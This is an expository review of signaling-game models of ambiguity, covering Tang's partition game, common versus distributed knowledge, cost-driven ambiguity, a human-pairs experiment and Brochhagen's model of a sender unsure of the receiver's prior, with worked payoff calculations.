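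Iris could learn more by using other signals. Suppose she and Nora also have the words "fan" for machines 1 and 4 and "pump" for machines 2 and 3. If Nora is watching the ground-floor fan, "fan" earns 1 and "pump" earns 1/2. If she is watching the ground-floor pump, "pump" earns 1 and "fan" earns 1/2, so Iris can tell from one round which of the two Nora is watching. A third pair of words, one for machines 1 and 3 and the other for machines 2 and 4, would test the remaining pairs of machines. With all three pairs of words, Iris could find out whether Nora can tell any two machines apart, and so identify which of the 15 partitions Nora has.

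A vaguer signal can also be a better test of Nora's partition. If Iris said only that something had broken, a Nora with 1|234 would earn 1 when machine 1 failed and 1/3 otherwise, and no other partition fits these payoffs. But Iris would communicate less successfully while learning this, because their average payoff would be 1/2, compared with 3/4 for "downstairs" and "upstairs".

The model also lets the sender see the exact payoff. In practice, Nora would have to choose one machine to repair, and Iris would see only whether she chose correctly. If Nora guesses at random when she can't identify the machine, one failure proves that she couldn't identify it, but a success may be luck. The probability of guessing correctly between two machines ten times in a row is about one in 1,000. Iris could still distinguish the same candidates by estimating the payoffs from repeated rounds, but learning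 would take longer.

### Knowing a partition without knowing the cell

Tang argues that if Iris and Nora have learned each other's partitions, they can combine them into a common belief, 1|2|34, which serves as the common ground of their conversation. Each of its cells is the overlap between one of Iris's cells and one of Nora's. This makes it the coarsest common refinement of the two partitions, the least detailed partition that keeps every distinction either of them can make. According to Tang, two signals with the meanings 123||4 are then enough to communicate every state precisely.

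They would be enough for someone who had the combined partition. That person would know whether the broken machine was 1, 2 or one of the upstairs pair, and the signal would separate machine 3 from machine 4. But neither Iris nor Nora has the combined partition. Suppose machine 2 fails and Iris sends the signal for "1, 2 or 3". Nora can see that machine 1 is running, which leaves {2, 3}. She knows that Iris can hear which floor a noise comes from, but not which floor it came from today. She has to guess, and they earn 1/2.

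The same happens when machine 3 fails. Nora's average over the four machines is 3/4, the same as with "downstairs" and "upstairs". When Iris is the receiver, she cannot tell machines 1 and 2 apart using the new signals. This objection is not in Tang's paper, but it follows from Tang's rule that the receiver combines the signal with its own cell.

Tang's argument conflates what logicians and economists call distributed knowledge and common knowledge. Distributed knowledge is what a group's members could learn by sharing everything they know. For agents with partitions, as Crescenzi explains, it corresponds to the coarsest common refinement. Common knowledge corresponds to the finest common coarsening, which keeps only the distinctions that both agents can make and that each can rely on the other to make. Iris can't distinguish machine 1 from machine 2, and Nora can't distinguish machine 2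 from machines 3 and 4, so their common coarsening puts all four machines in one cell. Before anyone uses the radio, their only common knowledge about the fault is that it is in one of the four machines.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the standard model of common knowledge implicitly assumes that all agents know one another's partitions. So in that model, common knowledge is still the coarsening of the agents' partitions even when they have learned each other's.

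To reach the refinement, agents have to share what they know about the present case. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets (2021) describe three agents, none of whom knows a certain fact, although any two could work it out together. If two of them tell each other everything they know, the fact becomes common knowledge between them. In the same way, Iris would have to tell Nora which floor the noise came from. If she also sent one of Tang's two signals, she would have three possible messages: "downstairs, and 1, 2 or 3"; "upstairs, and 1, 2 or 3"; and "upstairs, and 4". These amount to the language 12||3||4, which lets Nora identify every machine. Tang mentions this language but argues that players would prefer 123||4 if each signal had a cost.

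### What the sender gains

Knowing the receiver's partition helps a sender choose signals. The receiver already knows which cell contains the state, but not which state in that cell it is, so the sender needs different signals only for states in the same cell. It can reuse those signals in other cells, and needs only as many as there are states in the largest cell. Tang does not state this rule, but it follows from the game.

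Nora's largest cell is {2, 3, 4}, so a sender who wants her to be right every time needs three signals. Iris's cells contain two machines each, so two signals are enough, such as one for "1 or 3" and one for "2 or 4" (13||24). If machine 2 fails, Iris already knows the fault is downstairs, so when she hears the signal for "2 or 4", she concludes that it is machine 2. "Fan" and "pump" would work equally well. "Downstairs" and "upstairs" would earn only 1/2 because they repeat what she already knows.

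A simple count gives the average payoff for any language and any receiver. Take all the overlaps between a signal's meaning and one of the receiver's cells, leaving out the empty ones. An overlap with *g* states earns 1/*g* in each of them, so it contributes exactly 1 to the total. Since the states are equally likely, the average payoff is

number of non-empty overlaps / number of states.

Iris's cells and the signals 13||24 have four overlaps, one for each machine, so the average is 1. In any two-signal language, Nora's large cell can produce at most two overlaps and her small cell one, so she can earn at most 3/4.

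A single language for both directions has to use different signals for machines that either Iris or Nora would confuse. The signals 13||2||4 do this, so each of them can identify every machine when she is the receiver, which is what Tang hoped to achieve with two signals.

The largest-cell rule is a special case of a result in information theory, where a receiver's private clue is called side information. *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel* (2024) describes the general method. Each state is a point, and two points are linked if the receiver could have the same clue in both states. The points are then colored so that linked points never share a color, and each color is a signal. *Improved Source Coding Exponents via Witsenhausen's Rate* (2010) reports Witsenhausen's proof that the smallest number of messages that rules out error equals the smallest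 number of colors. When the clues partition the states into cells, all states in the same cell are linked and states in different cells are not, so the smallest number of colors is the size of the largest cell.

Only the sender adjusts, since the receiver just needs to know what the signals mean and which cell it is in. This is compatible with simulations of a related signaling game by Główka, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023) in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints*, where context-dependent communication appeared to require a sender who was aware of the context. *The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games* shows that ambiguous signals can transfer information perfectly, and remain stable under evolution, when outside cues provide the missing information. Neither result removes the need to agree on the signals. If Iris and Nora have only "downstairs"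 and "upstairs", discovering that 13||24 would be better does not give them words with those meanings.

A sender may not need to identify the receiver's partition completely. In the six-state example, the sender can't decide between 12|3456 and 1234|56. Each partition's largest cell has four states, so the sender would need four signals even if it knew which partition was right. The four signals 15||26||3||4 work for both, because 1 and 5 are in different cells under either candidate, and so are 2 and 6. The sender therefore needs no extra signals to handle the remaining uncertainty. But if the sender allows for all 31 two-cell partitions of six states, the payoffs also fit 1256|34. Every two states then share a cell in at least one remaining candidate, so a sender who wants to rule out error needs six signals, as many as if the receiver had no private information.

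## How incomplete knowledge of a partner changes which signals are used

In Tang's six-state example, the sender used the signals 12||34||56 throughout and could not work out from the payoffs whether the receiver's partition was 12|3456 or 1234|56, however long they played. With a vaguer signal, the sender could usually have found out in a round or two.

Suppose Iris and Nora now look after a building with three floors and two machines on each, numbered from the bottom up. Nora can hear a breakdown on only one floor. Her partition is 12|3456 if that is the ground floor and 1234|56 if it is the top floor. When Iris names the floor, Nora has two machines left to choose between in either case, so they earn 1/2.

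Suppose machine 1 fails and Iris says only "not the top floor", which covers machines 1 to 4. If Nora can hear the ground floor, she narrows this down to machines 1 and 2, and they earn 1/2. If she can hear only the top floor, she already knew it was quiet, so she still has four machines to choose between, and they earn 1/4. Iris can therefore infer from the payoff which floor Nora can hear.

The same works for Tang's whole list of five candidates. These are the payoffs when the sender has only the two signals 1234||56.

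| Receiver's possible cells | State 1 | States 2 and 3 | State 4 | States 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so the sender can now learn the receiver's partition whichever candidate is true. The two candidates the sender could not tell apart before now give different payoffs in states 1 to 4, which occur in two-thirds of rounds. A sender who has narrowed the candidates to those two needs 1.5 rounds on average to tell which is true.

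The sender can learn about the receiver's knowledge from a payoff only if the signal leaves several states possible, so that the receiver must use what it already knows to choose among them. If the sender uses a separate signal for every state, the signal alone identifies the state, so the payoff is always 1 and the sender never learns anything about the receiver's partition.

The vaguest signal is not always the best test. "Something has broken" was enough to reveal that Nora had 1|234 in the four-machine building, and it would also reveal 12|3456 here. But if each of Nora's two cells contained three machines, she would always have three to choose between, so they would earn 1/3 every day whichever of the ten such partitions she had. Naming the floor would separate some of them. Nora would identify the broken machine only when it was on the middle floor if she had 123|456, but every time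 if she had 135|246.

### What a test costs

If Iris thinks the two remaining candidates are equally likely, being vague gives her an expected loss of 1/8 in the round that settles the question. She loses nothing if Nora hears the ground floor and 1/4 if Nora hears the top floor.

If Iris learns that Nora hears the ground floor, she can drop one of her three signals, because the two signals 1234||56 earn 1/2 on average, the same as naming the floor. If she learns that Nora hears the top floor, she should keep naming the floor, because the two signals earn only 1/3. If each signal in the language lowers her payoff by *c* per round, the answer raises her payoff by *c* per round with probability 1/2. At *c* = 0.05, this gain makes up for the expected loss after about five rounds. If *c* = 0 and these are her only languages, the answer doesn't help her, because naming the floor is at least as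 good in both cases.

*On the purpose of ambiguous utterances* proposes that language users learn about each other's private knowledge by watching how they resolve ambiguity. If someone asks for "the blue one" when there are two blue objects on the table, the listener has to choose using their own opinions, beliefs or preferences, and the choice reveals them. Achimova, Scontras and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Learning about others* with a reference game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener picks one. Participants could infer a listener's preferences from the object the listener picked after an ambiguous description. When participants chose the descriptions themselves, some deliberately chose ambiguous ones to learn about the listener, while others preferred unambiguous ones. The ability to learn from a listener's choice was therefore more widespread than the deliberate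 use of ambiguity to do so.

Uncertainty about a listener can also lead speakers to use vague language to protect themselves. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but doesn't know the listener's politics. Calling the result "interesting" rather than "amazing" lets the speaker back down if the listener is dismayed. Unlike Iris, who is trying to discover what Nora knows, this speaker is hiding an opinion.

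### Tang's simulation

Tang used a simulation to find out which signals players would come to prefer when they can't fully learn each other's beliefs. The players have the partitions 123|456 and 12|3456, and the sender can choose among three languages: 12||34||56, 1234||56 and the single signal 123456, which covers everything. In each round, chance decides the state and which player is the sender. The sender picks a language with a probability proportional to its weight, as in urn learning, and the weight then changes by

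payoff + *l* × (number of candidate beliefs ruled out) − *c* × (number of signals in the language).

The middle term is a reward for learning. The value of ruling out one candidate is *l*, and the penalty for each signal is *c*. All three languages start with the same weight.

Tang ran 200 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of *l* and *c*, and in each trial recorded which language had the highest average probability of being chosen.

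| Learning credit *l* | Signal cost *c* | Three signals did best | Two signals did best | One signal did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5% of trials | 22.5% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% | 41% | 45% |

The language with a single signal, which conveys no information, most often performed best in both cases. Tang attributes this to savings in signal costs and to what the sender learns from ambiguous signals. A short calculation can separate the two effects.

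Counting the overlaps between signals and cells, as before, gives the average payoffs. Each player is the receiver half the time.

| Language | Payoff when the receiver has {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | Payoff when the receiver has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | Average | Average after signal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signals | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 7/12 − 3*c* |
| Two signals | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 2*c* |
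| One signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 − *c* |

Tang's chapter prints 4/9 instead of 1/2 for the two-signal language, and with 4/9 that language would not be the best for any value of the cost *c*. With the correct figure, and no credit for learning, three signals are best if *c* is below 1/12, two if it is between 1/12 and 1/6, and one if it is above 1/6.

Neither of Tang's two costs is that high. Three signals should do best at *c* = 0.05 and two at *c* = 0.15, though only narrowly in the second case (0.20 per round against 0.18 for the single signal). The saving in signal costs therefore can't explain why the single signal did best in 77% and 45% of trials, which leaves the learning credit as the explanation.

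In the first round, when all five candidates are still possible, the three-signal language rules out 1.5 candidates on average, the two-signal language 2.8 and the single signal 3.8. (Tang gives 1.5, 3 and 3.5.) Adding the credit gives these expected changes in weight:

| | Three signals | Two signals | One signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l* = 0.2, *c* = 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| *l* = 0.1, *c* = 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

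These figures match the simulation results well. The single signal is clearly ahead in the first row and almost level with the two-signal language in the second.

But the figures are for a sender who has learned nothing yet. Each player has only four false candidates to rule out. If each could be credited only once, the two players' credits would total at most 8*l*, or 1.6 when *l* = 0.2. Over 2,000 rounds at *c* = 0.15, the two-signal language would earn about 400 from payoffs after costs. A few early credits can still give a language a lead in urn learning, but the language with the best payoff after costs should gain ground as play goes on. At *c* = 0.05, that is the three-signal language. Tang reports the reverse, that the most precise language had some advantage early on and lost it in the long run.

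This looks more like a credit that players kept earning in every round, including for candidates they had already ruled out. Tang doesn't say which rule the program used. If the credit never ends, the preference for vagueness follows almost directly from the size of *l*. Even if signals carried no penalty, the two-signal language would score higher than the three-signal one for any *l* above 1/16.

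The simulation shows that a sender who earns a fixed reward for ruling out candidates will favor vague signals, but it does not justify the size of that reward. A better-founded reward would depend on how much the information improves the sender's later choices, as with the signal Iris could save, and would fall to zero once there was nothing left to learn. The model from Achimova and Scontras's group comes closer to this. Its speaker values an utterance by how much they expect to learn from the listener's response, so they have no reason to test a listener whose preferences they already know.

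### Saving signals when the context is known

Languages could be full of ambiguous words even if nobody used one to test a partner. In Santana's model in *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling*, ambiguity requires only a known context and a penalty for using signals. Mühlenbernd (2020) examined a small version of this model in *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games* and found that the conclusion depends on who is penalized and for what.

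The game has four equally likely states and four signals. The receiver can learn from the context whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. The sender does not have to discover this partition, 12|34. Players can communicate perfectly in three ways, which Mühlenbernd calls perfect signaling (four precise signals), full ambiguity (two signals that each cover one state from each context) and partial ambiguity (one ambiguous signal and two precise ones). Each extra signal may reduce the sender's payoff, and consulting the context may reduce the receiver's.

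Santana considered the case in which keeping more signals lowers only the sender's payoff. Full ambiguity is then evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of newcomers with a different strategy cannot take over. Perfect signaling is not stable, because receivers in a population that uses it can start consulting the context without lowering their own payoffs. Once enough receivers do, senders can raise their payoffs by giving up some of their signals.

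Mühlenbernd points out that this advantage is tiny when the cost is tiny, because a population then reaches full ambiguity only if it starts very close to it. If only the receiver bears a cost, the reverse argument shows that only perfect signaling is stable. If the sender and receiver both bear a cost, full ambiguity and perfect signaling are both stable. In that case, with rare random mutations and unlimited time, the population spends nearly all its time in whichever of the two has the lower cost.

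Over shorter periods, partial ambiguity did best. Mühlenbernd ran eight sets of 1,000 simulations, covering four combinations of costs and two ways for the 100 agents to imitate more successful ones. Many populations never agreed on a system, but in all eight sets, those that did agreed on partial ambiguity more often than on either alternative. When the three strategies competed directly with equal small costs, 39.2% of starting populations ended up with partial ambiguity and 30.4% with each of the others. Partial ambiguity remained the most common outcome as long as the two costs differed by less than about 0.03.

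Partial ambiguity has the advantage because it works best when an agent doesn't know which system its next partner uses. When an agent with perfect signaling meets one with full ambiguity and they take turns as sender, they succeed only 3/4 of the time, because the first agent ignores context as a receiver and misreads half of the second's signals. An agent with partial ambiguity succeeds 7/8 of the time with either of them. Against an equal mix of all three, it averages 11/12 before costs, while each of the others averages 7/8.

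*Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI communication*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reaches a similar conclusion about machines that talk to many different people. In its computational models, ambiguity can make up for differences in what communicators mean by their signals. The paper therefore suggests that a machine should use a moderately ambiguous code at first with each new user, which it calls the "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis. The ambiguous code is useful because it works tolerably well with many partners before the agent has learned anything about the current one, and neither model involves testing the partner.

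In simulations with neural networks, Główka and colleagues found that a penalty on vocabulary size was enough to produce context-dependent signals, as long as the sender could see which objects the receiver had to choose from. The receiver picked the available object that best matched the signal, without interpreting the signal differently in different contexts. The sender did not have to learn anything about the receiver by trial and error.

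### When an approximate answer is good enough

Ambiguity can be beneficial even without context. O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, studied signals for things that vary by degree, such as temperature or the ripeness of fruit. The states lie along a line, and an act that is nearly right earns nearly the full payoff. The model subtracts from both players' payoffs for each signal in their language.

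With *n* signals and equally likely states, the best plan is to divide the line into *n* equal stretches, each with its own signal, and have the receiver choose the act that suits the middle of the stretch. Each extra signal shortens the stretches and reduces the receiver's errors, but the improvement shrinks as signals are added. O'Connor proves that going from *n* − 1 signals to *n* can raise the average payoff by at most *m*/*n*, where *m* is the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. If each signal also lowers the payoff by a set amount, however small, the improvement from adding another eventually falls below that amount. So even with infinitely many states, the best language has a finite number of signals, and each of them is ambiguous.

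O'Connor gives an example with 100 states, in which the payoff is 100 minus the distance between the state and the act. The best language has two signals if each signal in the language reduces the payoff by 5, and five signals if each reduces it by 1. When *n* signals divide a line of length *L* into equal stretches, the receiver misses by *L*/(4*n*) on average. If each signal reduces the payoff by *c*, the sum of the average miss and the total reduction, *cn*, is smallest when *n* is close to the square root of *L*/(4*c*). This gives 2.2 and 5 for O'Connor's two cases. With 1,000 states and a reduction of 1 per signal, it gives 15.8, and O'Connor's answer is 16.

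The result does not hold for every finite game. Precise signals are still best when there are few states, sending a signal reduces the payoff only slightly, and a slightly wrong act is much worse than the right one. Tang's game meets the last condition, because an act that suits a neighboring state earns nothing.

O'Connor considers this explanation compatible with Santana's because the two apply to different signals. Vervet monkeys use one alarm call for hawks, whether near or far, and much the same response works in both cases. The word "dangerous" can describe a rattlesnake or a scheming coworker, but these call for different responses, so the listener needs context to know which is meant.

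Other explanations don't depend on signal costs. O'Connor describes how Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that senders may be deliberately vague when their interests differ from the receiver's. For example, a man who doesn't want to give his age might say that he is "not 25 anymore". Tang (2022), in *Ambiguity Advantage Under Meaning Activation*, argues that ambiguity is an inevitable feature of learning a language, even when complexity carries no penalty.

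Ambiguous words have so many possible causes that their presence is weak evidence that speakers use them to learn about each other. How their use changes over time would be better evidence. If people use ambiguity as a test, they should use it most with strangers and less once they have learned what they wanted to find out. If they use it to save effort by relying on what the listener already knows, they should use it more as they get to know each other. O'Connor's explanation predicts no change, because it doesn't depend on who the partner is.

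### What human pairs do

*The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games* also describes an experiment on whether people use outside cues to get by with ambiguous signals.

Fifty participants played online in 25 fixed pairs for 30 rounds, taking turns as sender. The sender saw a picture of an apple, a banana or grapes and sent a symbol such as $ or &, and the receiver guessed the fruit. Each correct guess earned both players 10 points, worth 10 pence. In every block of six rounds, each player had to signal each fruit once, so the researchers could see which code each player was using in that block.

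Each pair played one of three games. Five pairs had three symbols and no other information. Ten pairs had three symbols, and the receiver also saw one of two cues, each of which narrowed the possibilities to two fruits. One fruit appeared only with the first cue, another only with the second, and the third with either. A pair could therefore use the same symbol for the first two fruits and still succeed every time. The other ten pairs had the same cues but only two symbols, so they could succeed every time only by using an ambiguous symbol for those two fruits.

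The researchers compared the pairs' codes in the last six rounds with simulated populations of 100 agents that imitated more successful ones.

| Game | Human pairs | Simulated populations |
|---|---|---|
| Three symbols, no cue | 5 of 5 precise | 86% precise, 14% imperfect |
| Three symbols and a cue | 8 of 10 precise, none perfectly ambiguous, 1 imperfect, 1 failed | 34% precise, 35% perfectly ambiguous, 31% imperfect |
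| Two symbols and a cue | 7 of 10 perfectly ambiguous, 3 failed | 44% perfectly ambiguous, 56% imperfect |

Most pairs with two symbols used the cues, so people could use them when they had to. No pair with three symbols settled on a perfectly ambiguous code, although the simulated populations settled on perfectly ambiguous and precise codes equally often. Ten pairs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain this result. Eight of the pairs reached a perfect code, and all eight codes were precise. If both kinds had been equally likely, the probability of this would have been 1 in 256.

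The researchers suggest that people prefer to rely only on a partner who shares their goal, rather than on both the partner and an outside cue. A simpler possibility is that players find it natural to signal a new fruit with a symbol that doesn't mean anything yet, since the third symbol was free.

The result fits the calculations for Tang's game, in which the most precise language is best when signals cost little and the sender earns nothing for learning. Because the game supplied the cues, participants had no private beliefs to discover in each other, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used ambiguity as a test. The researchers expect ambiguous codes to become more common if extra signals are costly, if the players' interests partly conflict, or if people play in larger groups. Earlier experiments with larger groups and no cues often ended in imperfect codes.

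## How an agent weighs the risk of being misunderstood

A sender who relies on what the receiver already believes risks being misunderstood. In Tang's game, even a vague signal brings some reward, but when private beliefs are priors, a receiver who hears "bat" may confidently pick the wrong meaning. Brochhagen modeled how a sender who can't see the receiver's prior chooses between a short ambiguous word and a longer, safer phrase.

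### Choosing words by imagining a listener

Brochhagen built on the rational speech act model, in which speakers choose words by imagining how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by imagining how a speaker chose them. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the basic version in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain it in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* with an example in which a speaker has to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square using only one word, which can be "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

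The reasoning starts from a literal listener, who considers only which objects the word is true of. If all three objects are equally likely, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each, and one who hears "circle" is certain that the speaker means the blue circle.

The speaker chooses a word *m* for an object *s* with a probability proportional to

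exp(λ × [log ρ(*s* | *m*) − *c*(*m*)]).

Here ρ(*s* | *m*) is the probability that the literal listener gives to *s* after hearing *m*, and *c*(*m*) is the cost of the word, such as the effort of saying it. λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best word. With λ = 1 and no costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third, because the literal listener is twice as likely to choose the right object after hearing "circle". A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" equally often.

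A pragmatic listener uses these habits to infer what the speaker meant. Speakers say "blue" half the time when they mean the blue square but only a third of the time when they mean the blue circle, because they usually say "circle" instead. A listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the square a probability of 3/5 and the circle 2/5.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured how much each object stood out. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets on words and 0.99 with the bets on objects. The correlation for objects was still 0.87 when Frank and Goodman left out predictions of 0 and 100.

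To predict the bets on objects, Frank and Goodman used the third group's average bets as every listener's prior and treated it as common knowledge between speaker and listener. But a different prior can reverse the interpretation. In the example with the three shapes, a listener who thinks the blue circle is more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square will take "blue" to mean the circle. A speaker who doesn't know the listener's prior can't tell which object the listener will take the word to mean.

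Researchers have since extended the approach to longer exchanges. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes an AI planner that issues a series of alerts with a fixed limit on how much it can say. The planner keeps a model of the listener's beliefs, updates it as the situation changes, and chooses how specific each alert should be to make those beliefs as accurate as possible.

### A sender who is unsure of the receiver's prior

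In Brochhagen's model, the sender assigns a probability to each prior the receiver might have. In the earlier example, "bat" could mean either the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose the sender can also say "flying bat", which is true only of the animal, or "baseball bat", which is true only of the equipment.

The receiver is the literal-minded one from that example. In symbols, a receiver with prior *pr* interprets message *m* as state *s* with probability

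ρ(*s* | *m*, *pr*) = *L*(*s*, *m*) *pr*(*s*) / Σ *L*(*s*′, *m*) *pr*(*s*′),

where *L*(*s*, *m*) is 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all states *s*′. The receiver therefore always understands the long phrases, while "bat" leaves its prior as it was.

The sender doesn't know *pr*, so it averages over the possibilities. If *P*(*pr*) is the probability it gives to each prior, its estimate of the chance of being understood is

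*U*(*s*, *m*) = Σ *P*(*pr*) ρ(*s* | *m*, *pr*),

where the sum runs over the possible priors. It then sends *m* with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × [*U*(*s*, *m*) − *c*(*m*)]).

After each round, the sender finds out whether the receiver understood, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new *P*(*pr*) ∝ *P*(*pr*) × Σ ρ(*s*′ | *m*, *pr*).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The sum contains only the true state after a success and all the other states after a failure, because the sender then learns only that the receiver chose one of them. Either way, the sum is the probability that a receiver with that prior would have produced the observed result. As in Tang's game, the sender can learn about the receiver only from an ambiguous message.

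### When the short word is worth the risk

In Brochhagen's simulations, a success scores 1, and sending a message subtracts 0.4 if it is long or 0.1 if it is short. A long phrase is always understood, so it always scores 0.6. The short message, "bat", scores on average the chance of being understood minus 0.1, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 0.7.

Suppose the receiver is either a zoologist, whose prior for the animal is 0.9, or a baseball player, whose prior for the animal is 0.1. If the sender gives the zoologist a probability of *x*, the chance that "bat" will convey the animal is

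0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*.

This exceeds 0.7 when *x* is above 0.75. By the same calculation, "bat" is worth the risk for the equipment when *x* is below 0.25. Between those values, the sender does better with the long phrases for both.

Now suppose the sender starts with *x* = 0.8 and says "bat" for the animal.

| | Probability of a zoologist | Chance that "bat" conveys the animal | Chance that "bat" conveys the equipment | Best use of "bat" |
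|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.26 | For the animal |
| After a success | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.12 | For the animal |
| After a failure | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 | None |

After a failure, a sender who always picks the best message will use only the long phrases. These reveal nothing about the receiver, so the sender's belief stays at 0.31. Yet "bat" would have been useful with either receiver, since a zoologist would have understood it as the animal nine times in ten, and a baseball player as the equipment just as often. The sender stops using the word because it doesn't know which of them it is talking to.

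A less reliable sender can escape because at λ = 20, the value used in Brochhagen's simulations, it would still say "bat" for the equipment about 28% of the time. If that failed too, the receiver must have thought of the animal. The two failures would cancel out, returning the sender's belief to exactly 0.8.

The sender's caution also depends on how the model scores a misunderstanding. Frank and Goodman's speaker uses the logarithm of the probability of being understood, which heavily penalizes a message that is very unlikely to be understood. If Brochhagen's sender averaged these logarithms over the two receivers, with the same costs, it would say "bat" for the animal only when *x* was above 0.91.

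### Stopping too early

Brochhagen simulated 10,000 pairs of players for 50 rounds each, starting each pair with random priors. The players' own priors also changed with experience. Much as in urn learning, a player assigned a state more probability after a success and less after a failure, so both players' priors moved toward the true frequencies.

The table gives the sender's average payoff after 50 rounds. A sender who used only long messages would earn 0.60 in every row. Brochhagen also tested a variant, the "preemptive" update.

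| Frequency of state 1 | Highest possible | Basic update | Preemptive update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

A sender earns the maximum only if it uses the short message for the more common state and the receiver always interprets it that way. With the basic update, senders achieved only 7%, 38% and 44% of the possible gain over long messages.

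The partners' priors were nearly identical by the end, so differences between them can't explain the shortfall. When one state was much more common, most receivers would have understood the short message, but many senders had never gathered the evidence they needed to know this. Their caution was more reasonable in the even context, because a receiver who thinks both states are equally likely will misinterpret the short message half the time.

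Many senders had little reason to try the short message in the first place. Each started with a belief centered near its own prior, and a number *q* between 0 and 20 set how confident it was that the receiver's prior was similar. At *q* = 0 the sender considered every prior equally likely. From Brochhagen's formula for these beliefs, a sender whose own prior for a state is *p* should use the short message for it at the start only if

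*p* > 0.7 + 0.4/*q*.

Even at *q* = 20, *p* has to be above 0.72. If all values of *p* and *q* are equally likely, only about 45% of senders start out with a reason to use the short message for either state. Others try it, meet a receiver with the opposite prior, and give up after an early failure.

Senders who adopted the short message tended to overestimate how strongly the receiver favored the common state. This did no harm, because they would have chosen the same message with an accurate belief.

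### Assuming that the receiver is adapting too

The basic update does not account for the receiver learning from the same states as the sender. Brochhagen's preemptive update does, by also multiplying the probability of each possible prior by *pr*(*s*), the probability that this prior gives to the state that just occurred. The sender can then revise its beliefs about the receiver even after a long message.

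When one state was more common, this nearly eliminated the problem, and the average payoff reached the maximum when that state occurred 90% of the time. But senders did worse than if they had never used the short message when the states were equally common.

A sender who starts with *q* = 0 first estimates a 1/2 chance that the short message will convey state 1. If state 1 comes up twice in a row and the sender uses the long message both times, the estimate rises to 2/3 and then to 3/4, which is enough to make the short message seem worthwhile. When the states are equally common, the first two rounds bring the same state half the time, but that state is no more likely in later rounds. Brochhagen explains that the receiver's prior settles near 1/2 in this context, while senders tend to infer a stronger leaning toward one state, so they try the short message and often fail.

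### Cautious and risky people

In a 2018 dissertation, Brochhagen compared the model with the choices of 40 people in an experiment reported in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues, 2017). The participants played in pairs and had three made-up words for two objects. "Zopudon" and "zopekil" each named one object, and "zop" could mean either. Senders had to hold down a button while the letters appeared one at a time, so "zop" was quicker to send. Each person sent 32 messages, 24 of them about the more common object. The fastest and most accurate pair would win a reward.

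The receiver chose the right object in 93.8% of rounds, but people got there in different ways. Brochhagen sorted them by their choices as senders:

| Sender's behavior | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Used "zop" mainly for the common object | 11 |
| Used "zop" mainly for the rare object | 4 |
| Almost always used the long words | 7 |
| Mixed or changed strategies | 10 |
| Had more than three failures | 8 |

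Brochhagen then fitted a model with two types of sender. Cautious senders began with no idea of the receiver's prior, and risky senders began fairly sure that it matched their own. People split almost evenly between the two types. The model was much better at predicting the choices of people who kept to the long words, or to "zop" for the common object, than the choices of people who had many failures. It couldn't explain why anyone would start by using "zop" for the rare object.

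Some players said they chose long words because they were uncertain, and one wrote, "I prefer to be safe than sorry." But the fit alone can't show that uncertainty about the partner made people cautious. Brochhagen assumed the costs of the words rather than measuring them, and acknowledges that a preference for long words could produce the same behavior. People in another condition played alone, with words that all took the same time to send, and still tended to choose the unambiguous ones, so some of the apparently cautious players may simply have liked clear words.

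### When it pays to experiment

Brochhagen's sender considers only the current round. Suppose it thinks the zoologist and the baseball player are equally likely, and that both meanings come up equally often. Saying "bat" for the animal would earn 0.4 on average, 0.2 less than the long phrase would, so the sender doesn't try it.

But either result would be useful. A success would raise the probability of a zoologist to 0.9, and a failure would lower it to 0.1. Either way, "bat" would then have an 82% chance of conveying one of the two meanings. Using it for that meaning would earn 0.12 more than the long phrase each time the meaning came up, or 0.06 more per round on average. These gains would make up for the expected loss from the experiment within four more rounds, so a sender who cared enough about later rounds would try "bat" now.

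Fudenberg and He (2016) studied patient senders of this kind in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*. Each sender has a type, a private fact that affects its payoffs and stays the same for life. One of their examples has two types, two signals and two responses, and can be told as a story about job applicants.

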